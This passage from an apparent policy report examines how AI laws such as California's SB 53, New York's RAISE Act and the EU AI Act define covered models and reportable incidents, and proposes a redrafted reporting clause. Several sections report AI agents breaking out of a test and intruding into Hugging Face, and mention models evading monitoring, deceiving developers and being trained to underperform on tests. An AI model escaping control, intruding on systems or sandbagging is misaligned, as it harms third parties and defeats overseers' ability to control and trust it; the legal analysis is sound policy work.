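The rule on cumulative training helps more. A developer that keeps training one model will eventually cross the threshold, and the duties then apply to the updated version. But the rule gives companies a reason to start a new model instead of extending an old one, or to stop training just below the threshold. It also depends on whether an updated model is still the same model, and the formula provides no way to determine that.

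The definition of a frontier developer is durable in one respect, because it covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company therefore remains covered when it moves to more efficient methods. But the legislature limited most of the duties, one by one, to frontier models, when it could have used developer status to reach the company's other powerful models.

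### An incident below a different threshold

Thresholds for reporting incidents, like compute thresholds, can be set too high in these laws. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

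SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains this. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone does not fit easily into any of these categories.

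The definition depends partly on the compute threshold, because most of its categories refer to a frontier model. But the wording that probably excluded this incident describes harm, as advocates of technology-neutral drafting recommend, and it still did not cover the kind of event that the public most wanted to hear about. The drafters had imagined what an AI disaster would look like and left out near misses. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

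### Compute as a first filter

Compute is still useful. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and training runs above 10^25 operations remain expensive and fairly rare. A defender of thresholds would say that the number was meant to help a regulator decide where to look first, not to measure danger, much as a tax office uses an income threshold to choose whose returns to examine.

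This defence is good if the statute works that way. In the EU, crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In California, coverage depends only on compute, so the law covers a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not the most capable model in the world if it was trained with 9 × 10^25.

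Journalists and rivals also usually can't verify whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, although an auditor with access to the company's records can. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which means outsiders would have put some models on the wrong side of California's line.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The first version of SB 1047 had one as a back-up, covering models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It referred to commonly used benchmarks but named none, so a developer would have had to guess which ones counted. Benchmarks named in a statute could soon stop being useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says that most saturate "within years or even months", and once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test no longer separates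 the dangerous ones from the rest. A developer may also train a model to do badly on a test if a high score brings legal duties.

Replacing compute with another measure of training can be worse. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan published figures in which pretraining loss did not track capability. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement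 learning, which has its own alignment risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. This approach would be hard to game, but it would be hard to write into a statute because someone has to decide how to combine the results.

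**Developer-based triggers** cover a company because of its size or its spending on AI research, and apply to everything it builds. They would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models. They are simple to apply because accountants already produce the numbers, and improvements in algorithms affect them little. Their weakness is that they can miss a small, efficient developer with a dangerous model, a case that SB 53's findings mention.

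California may go further than any of these. In November 2026 a state review recommended baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Without a threshold, coverage would depend on the meaning of "AI company", and the legislature would face the question of definition that the EU spent three years on. It would probably also need lighter duties for small firms, which would bring back some kind of size test.

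**Designation** lets a regulator name the models or companies that a law covers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the data, evaluation results and the number of users. A designated provider knows for certain that the law covers it, which a vague definition would not tell it. But it finds out only when the regulator decides, possibly after release, and the regulator has to know that the model exists.

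### Keeping the definition current

A statute can specify who will update its definitions and how. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 compute threshold, and add other benchmarks and indicators, to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act's drafters were right to provide for these advances, which have since undermined compute thresholds. The Commission makes the changes through a delegated act, a measure that can amend specified parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object.

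California considered something similar and decided against it. SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). There was a decent reason to remove it, since the Attorney General also enforces SB 53 and would have decided which companies could be sued.

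The Department of Technology must still review the definitions each year and recommend whether to change them, but only the legislature can act on its advice. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure and only seven months before the deadline. It can still consider the disclosure, because the Act requires it to assess "recent evidence". It then has to reconcile instructions that now conflict, since the definition should apply to models at the frontier but also be simple, verifiable and known in advance. A compute threshold meets the last three requirements far better than the first. The Act also requires the department to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes,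 but Congress hasn't enacted one.

A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Who benefits depends on which provision expires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The states would have regained their powers if Congress had then done nothing, so companies that want a single national rule would have had a reason to press for a lasting law. If the safety duties themselves were due to expire, the same companies would have a reason to wait for them to end.

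Passing a new amendment is the slowest method on average, but it can be quick when a scandal coincides with a bill that is already moving. The EU's nudification ban began to apply eleven months after Grok's pictures spread in January 2026, because legislators could add it to an omnibus bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. They had no faster option, because the Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year but can't add to it by delegated act.

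### Limits on delegation

That difference between the threshold and the list of bans reflects a rule in the EU treaties. Legislators can delegate power over the "non-essential elements" of a law, but must settle the essential ones themselves. A threshold that creates a rebuttable presumption is probably non-essential, but a new prohibition with a fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover would be much harder to call non-essential.

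In the United States, Congress can let an agency fill in details if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this test leniently for almost a century, and the Supreme Court kept it in 2025. State constitutions have their own versions, some stricter.

Criminal law also raises the question of whether an official can decide what is a crime. *Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned a couple convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria. Chemists had been changing banned drugs slightly so that the new versions were not on the list, much as a new technique for making images could fall outside a statute's list of techniques. Congress had therefore let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily. The couple argued that this gave the executive too much power.

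The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the scheme. It did not decide whether delegations backed by criminal penalties need more than an intelligible principle, because this statute would have passed a stricter test. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider specified evidence of abuse and publish notice 30 days in advance. The ban could last at most eighteen months unless the government completed the full procedure.

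A legislature could copy these limits if it wanted an agency to update a criminal AI statute. The agency could add a technique to the list but could not remove the requirement of consent or reduce the mental element. This would be lawful in many places, but a new technique would not be covered until the agency added it. An intimate-image offence that covers an image "however made" avoids this gap because it does not depend on a list.

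The risk is greater when a criminal bill borrows a civil definition, as Minnesota's HF 5114 does. If the criminal law referred to a civil definition that an agency could revise, a change meant for companies could also make more people criminally liable. In that case, the criminal statute should use the definition as it stood on a given date.

The limits are looser for duties enforced by civil penalties, such as those in SB 53 (LegiScan's *Bill Text*). A company that crosses a threshold must write reports and can plan for the cost, so fair notice requires a publication date and a reasonable delay.

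### What the three federal bills cover

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills differ in what triggers their main duties.

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and its sponsors said it would affect only a "handful of companies". Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards. A mistake about who is covered would therefore do less damage than in the other two, whether the bill covered too many or too few.

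Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act centres on the release of advanced models, which would need approval. Release is easy to identify and hard to hide. But a company can use a model internally for months, including to build the next one, and a rule tied to release does not stop that. Early intimate-image laws had a similar gap, because they covered sharing a picture but not making it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would apply before both internal and external deployment and place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The regulator could therefore choose what to measure, starting with compute and switching to something better later. This is the most adaptable of the three approaches, but it also delegates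 the most power. Courts would look for a principle in the statute to guide the regulator's choice, and companies would want to know the limits before paying for a training run.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a developer could by then match a given model with about a fifteenth of the compute, so any compute threshold Congress wrote into the Act would be badly out of date before it applied.

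## Drafting rules for AI statutes, with a worked clause

A compute threshold in an AI statute and the word "photograph" in an image-abuse statute become outdated in much the same way. Both describe how something is made, so they stop matching what the legislature cared about once people learn to make it differently. This similarity is the main reason to expect image law to help people who write AI statutes. But the two kinds of law differ in whom they regulate, how courts read them and when they apply, so not every lesson from image law applies to AI.

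### How far the comparison holds

Image offences are mostly crimes, so courts resolve real doubt about a statute's meaning in favour of the accused. Duties on AI developers are mostly regulatory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Courts can read such a law more broadly, so drafters can use more general wording than they could in a criminal code.

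Poor wording can still weaken a regulatory law. A company's lawyers have to decide whether the statute applies, and an agency has to decide whether it agrees, long before a judge sees it. California officials, not a court, concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Strict construction played no part in that conclusion. A definition that plainly leaves something out fails in criminal and regulatory laws alike.

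AI duties also fall on a few expert firms. An AI company knows its own training runs in detail and employs people to read guidance, whereas a teenager using a phone app can't be expected to know how the app works. Technical terms therefore cause fewer fair-notice problems in AI law than in image law. SB 53 relies on that expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

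However, expertise also makes evasion easier. People who make fake nudes rarely choose their software with a statute in mind, but a developer can plan a training run around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. A regulator may not notice, because existing compute rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Drafters who rely on image law may therefore underestimate how quickly a technical definition will fail when the people it covers have the money and skill to avoid it.

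Gaps in an AI statute can also be harder to notice than gaps in intimate-image law. When a woman finds a fake of herself online and the police can't act, she and the prosecutor both know that the law has a gap. When an AI system escapes from a test, the company may be the only one that knows. If the law does not require a report, legislators may never hear of the case that would have persuaded them to change it. That would be a particular problem for SB 53, which Singer and colleagues see as aiming to produce evidence for later policy.

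The most important difference is timing. A court in an image case examines a picture that already exists, so a drafter can define the offence by what the picture shows. Frontier-AI laws are supposed to prevent disasters, so they have failed if they apply only after one has happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the reporting rules in both the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a harmful outcome before they apply. SB 53's category for deceptive models is an exception.

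The advice to define the harm and leave out the technique needs adjusting for preventive laws. Such a law has to describe warning signs as well as harms, and it usually needs some measurable feature to determine whom it covers before anything goes wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles influenced SB 53, accepts that a useful threshold is a compromise between the risk policymakers care about and what can be measured. Image law gives no reason to abandon technical proxies altogether, but it does give a reason to use them only to choose whom to regulate and to describe the events that matter without them.

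Legislators also had a fairly clear idea of intimate image abuse before they began drafting, whereas most of the AI disasters they worry about are hypothetical. That makes it harder to start an AI statute from the harm, because drafters are partly guessing what the harm will be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD was still calling "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024. Definitions still differ on whether a near miss counts.

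Drafting mistakes are in one respect easier to correct in AI law than in intimate-image-abuse law. A legislature can't extend an offence to what someone did last year, but it can apply a new safety duty to a model that has been in use for years, as long as the duty concerns what the company does after it takes effect.

Finally, the image cases are a biased sample, because when a definition works, defendants usually plead guilty and no court writes an opinion. The cases are therefore better evidence of which wording fails than of which wording lasts. Several of the replacement wordings are also only a year or two old.

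### Eight rules for drafters

These rules allow for the differences above. They all have costs, and following one sometimes makes another harder to follow.

**Drafters should first state the protected interest and the effect.** If Texas legislators had first agreed that the wrong was sexual exploitation, they probably would not have required an intent to deceive in their first deepfake offence. Settling the interest early may lose a bill votes, because a vague aim can hold together supporters who disagree about what the bill protects. Courts also rarely let a statement of purpose override a definition, so once drafters have settled the interest, they should check every operative word against it.

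**Nouns should describe content or function.** A Nova Scotia judge could not read "recording" to cover AI-made nudes, while an Amsterdam court had much less trouble applying "image" to them. General nouns tend to cover more than the legislature wants, which leaves courts to set the limits. This is a serious problem for AI law, because a definition of "AI system" broad enough for future designs may also cover a spreadsheet. But the conditions that trigger a duty can also narrow the statute. If a duty applies only when a system breaks into a computer or injures someone, it matters little whether a spreadsheet meets the definition.

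**Lists in a definition should be illustrative, and the statute should say so.** Colorado's statute listed camera-based media, which helped persuade the state's supreme court that the general words at the end of the list were just as limited. The phrase "including, but not limited to" helps, although judges sometimes read even that narrowly. A drafter can test a definition by deleting its list. If the definition no longer works, it depends on the list, which will need constant additions.

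The best argument for a closed list is that it tells people exactly what the law covers. This matters most when they could go to prison, so a criminal statute may need a closed list. But technical lists go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a classification of AI incidents by technique, designed before the transformer (the architecture behind most of today's language models), would now put most incidents under "other".

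**A statute should borrow a definition only from a law with the same purpose.** Minnesota took its list of intimate parts from a law on sexual contact, so its ban on nudification tools covers pictures of inner thighs. Writing a new definition takes longer, and companies reasonably object to following several versions. New York had a good reason to adopt California's definition of a "critical safety incident", since the two laws share a purpose.

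But New York also adopted its gaps. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, about four months before the Hugging Face break-in. Unless legislators amend it first, the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 with the same description of harm. Its regulator can add some reporting requirements by rule, which may be enough to close the gaps. A legislature that copies a definition should assign someone to check how well the original has worked.

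**A statute should put old and new means under one rule.** Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors may have to establish whether a picture is authentic before they know what else they must prove. England's single sharing offence avoids this problem. A single rule can fit some cases badly, though, and Canada was right to drop its privacy test for synthetic images. A drafter can keep the prohibition and the penalty the same and vary only the element that makes no sense for one kind of case. For example, an AI statute could impose one reporting duty for chatbots and autonomous agents but require different records for each.

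**A statute should leave out elements that only describe how the harm used to happen.** England's requirement of an intent to cause distress, which Parliament later replaced, was such an element. In AI law, the most likely equivalent is a requirement that the model has been released to the public. A model can be dangerous before customers get it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI models reached Hugging Face during an internal test.

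Removing an element like this widens the law, so the drafter has to find another limit. Drafters can easily test whether an element is incidental by imagining the same harm without it, and doing so would have revealed both of these problems. Legislators may object that nobody can tell in advance which elements are incidental, and sometimes that is true.

**An AI statute should limit its scope through the mental element, consent and safeguards.** State supreme courts upheld intimate-image laws largely because of what prosecutors had to prove about privacy, consent and knowledge, not because the laws defined an image with technical precision. Such limits are harder to prove than the number of operations used to train a model, and a small company may not be sure what they require. Companies can also exploit a knowledge requirement by choosing not to look.

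The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But a company that does no monitoring may never learn those facts, so a reporting duty works best alongside a duty to monitor.

**A statute should let someone amend its technical proxies and set a default that applies if nobody does.** A power to amend achieves little if its holder can leave it unused without consequence. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), experts and EU governments were urging an update in April 2026, and the Commission had not committed to one.

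The simplest default would be a formula that changed the threshold every year, but people disagree about whether it should rise or fall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the present threshold by the end of 2028, which may be why some people want it higher. Anthropic, by contrast, wants American legislators to lower their threshold to 10^25.

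A formula would settle that disagreement in advance, perhaps wrongly. A better rule would let an unreviewed threshold lapse and apply a broad test of company spending until the regulator sets a new threshold. Companies would then have a reason to press for the review. They could fairly object that a lapsing threshold makes planning harder, so the law should state the lapse date well in advance.

### A duty tied to one kind of model

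Incident reporting is a good subject for a worked example because many legislatures have yet to write such a duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 105 findings on the subject, of which 27 were provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting and 78 were confirmed absences. Suppose that a legislature starts with this clause:

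> A developer must report to the Office, within 15 days, any serious incident caused by a large language model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A serious incident is one that causes death, serious injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

The clause is invented, but its threshold, deadline and list of harms resemble those in SB 53. It is clear enough that a developer can work out in an afternoon whether its models are covered. We now consider five changes in technology.

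A model trained with less compute, such as 6 × 10^25 operations, falls outside the clause, however capable it is. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in unregulated, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But SB 53's description of harm would probably have excluded the break-in anyway, so lowering the threshold alone would not have been enough. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

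A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more of this computing power. *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold that attaches a duty to computing power used after training.

**A different architecture.** "Large language model" describes the dominant type of product when the clause was drafted. A model that controls robots or designs proteins may not produce language, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the term covers one that reads text but generates video. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by using "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

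That term still leaves out powerful specialized models, such as one trained only on biological data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has the same gap because it defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. It suggests a law could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

A chatbot usually does harm through a person who follows its advice, but an agent can run commands itself, using tools and permissions that another company may have supplied. The developer can then argue that the tool, not the model, caused the incident. The list of harms is a bigger obstacle, because an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can be a serious warning without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage.

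A stranger can modify an open-weight model and run it on rented computers. The developer has to report any incidents that result, but will probably never hear about them. The stranger knows what happened but can say that he is a user, not a developer, and has no duty to report it.

**Teams of agents with no single operator.** Agents can already "delegate hours of work to other agents", according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Suppose a travel firm's agent hires another company's agent to collect fares. That agent passes part of the job to a third company's agent, which breaks into an airline's database. The first agent may have given a careless instruction, the second passed on too much access, and the third guessed a password. The clause applies to an incident caused by "a" model, so each company can blame the other two. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may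 not keep enough information for anyone to trace what happened.

### The clause redrafted

The dollar amounts and time limits here are placeholders.

> (1) A covered organisation must report a serious incident to the Office within 72 hours of learning facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe its AI system took part.
>
> (2) A serious incident is an event in which an AI system, alone or with other systems or people:
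>
> (a) contributes materially to death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or an essential service;
>
> (b) enters another person's computer system, or takes that person's data or property, without permission; or
>
> (c) evades a safeguard meant to monitor, restrict or stop it, where harm under (a) was a realistic result.
>
> An event that stays inside a test designed to produce it is not a serious incident.
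>
> (3) An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs or take actions, however made. It includes the software and tools through which it acts.
>
> (4) An organisation's AI systems are those it developed, supplies or runs, whether or not they have been modified.
>
> (5) A covered organisation is one that:
>
> (a) spends more than $50 million a year on developing AI;
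>
> (b) has developed a model above a technical threshold in the Schedule; or
>
> (c) runs, in the course of business, an AI system that can act without a person approving each step.
>
> (6) The Office must review each threshold in the Schedule every year. If the Office does not confirm or replace a threshold within 18 months of its last review, the threshold lapses, and the amount in (5)(a) becomes $10 million until the Office sets a new threshold.
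>
> (7) A covered organisation must keep records that identify the other organisations whose systems worked with its own. Anyone may report an incident to the Office.

The technical proxy now appears only in subsections (5) and (6), which set out who has to report. The definition of a serious incident in subsection (2) does not depend on it, so if the number becomes outdated, some organisations may not have to report, but no type of event is excluded. The time limit follows New York's approach and starts when the organisation has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain.

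### The five changes again

A large developer now has to report because of what it spends, even if it trains its models with less compute. But if a small laboratory spends $8 million training an imitation of a stronger model and publishes the weights, the section doesn't apply unless the model exceeds a threshold in the Schedule or the laboratory also runs agents in its business. A legislature could lower the spending figure, but that would burden many start-ups that pose little danger.

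The new definition doesn't mention language, size or method, so it covers both the robot controller and the protein designer. The remaining gap is harm that happens where the developer can't see it. Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a poison. *Designing escalation criteria* describes incidents like this, in which the developer can see the dangerous exchange but not what the user does next. Under the redraft, the developer has no duty to report until it learns of an injury. Paragraph (c) may not help, because the user, rather than the model, evaded the safeguard.

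The same work argues for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the result. A legislature could add a paragraph covering help with weapons when those conditions are met. It would then have to decide how much help requires a report, and a chemistry student's homework might be reported to a regulator.

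**Agents that act.** Paragraph (b) would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and the exclusion for tests would not have applied because the effects went beyond the test. The rule is not unusually broad, since Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the same incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. They warn, however, that future incidents may not be. The redraft works less well when an agent persuades an employee to give it a password. The company could argue that the agent had permission, and a court would have to decide whether permission obtained by deception counts.

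A company that modifies an open-weight model and runs it as an agent now has to report, even if it has never trained a model of its own. The section doesn't cover a criminal acting alone, who would be unlikely to report himself anyway.

The last sentence of the redraft lets victims report instead, which may be more useful than it sounds. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But a victim may not realise that an AI system was involved, and she can report only after she has been harmed.

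**Teams of agents with no single operator.** Each of the three companies in the travel example must report once it has reasonable grounds, without waiting for the others to accept blame. The Office should be able to reconstruct the chain from their records. But perhaps none of them will ever have reasonable grounds, because the travel firm sees a list of fares, the fare collector sees a completed job, and the third company sees ordinary traffic. An agent left running on a stolen account is a worse problem, because no organisation admits to running it.

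The redraft also doesn't specify how to count intrusions. If a thousand copies of one agent make the same intrusion on the same afternoon, the company may owe one report or a thousand. The difference would matter a great deal if the penalty applied to each missed report. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count among the field's open problems.

### Where the new clause is vaguer

The original clause was easy to apply because it depended on two facts, a number and a death. The redraft requires judgment in several places, so a company that wants to comply may not know how.

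| Wording | Probably covered | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| "serious damage to... an essential service" | A hospital loses its patient records for a day | A bank's app is slow for an hour |
| "without permission" | An agent uses a stolen password | An agent copies a website that asks not to be copied |
| "runs" | A company operates agents for its customers | A cloud provider rents computers to that company |
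| "reasonable grounds" | The company's logs show the agent's commands | An anonymous message accuses the company's agent |

It is also much broader. A fatal crash involving a car's driving software would count if the manufacturer met one of the tests in subsection (5), and so would some errors by diagnostic software. Other regulators may already collect those reports. SB 53 addresses this overlap by letting a developer comply through federal reporting rules that the state has accepted as equivalent. Without a similar provision, the Office could receive so many routine reports that it overlooked a report of an escaped agent.

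The Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and promising not to penalise a company that made an honest mistake in a doubtful case. It could also raise the threshold for reports under paragraph (b), so that a company would only have to record a trivial intrusion. These steps leave a lot to the regulator's discretion, so a legislature that does not trust its regulator might reasonably prefer a narrower clause and accept having to amend it more often.

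This much vagueness is acceptable only if the penalties are civil. If legislators want prison terms for executives who hide incidents, they should write a separate offence for anyone who knows a report is due and deliberately withholds or falsifies it. An executive at a cloud provider who honestly misjudged whether the company "runs" its customers' agents would then face a dispute with a regulator but not prosecution.
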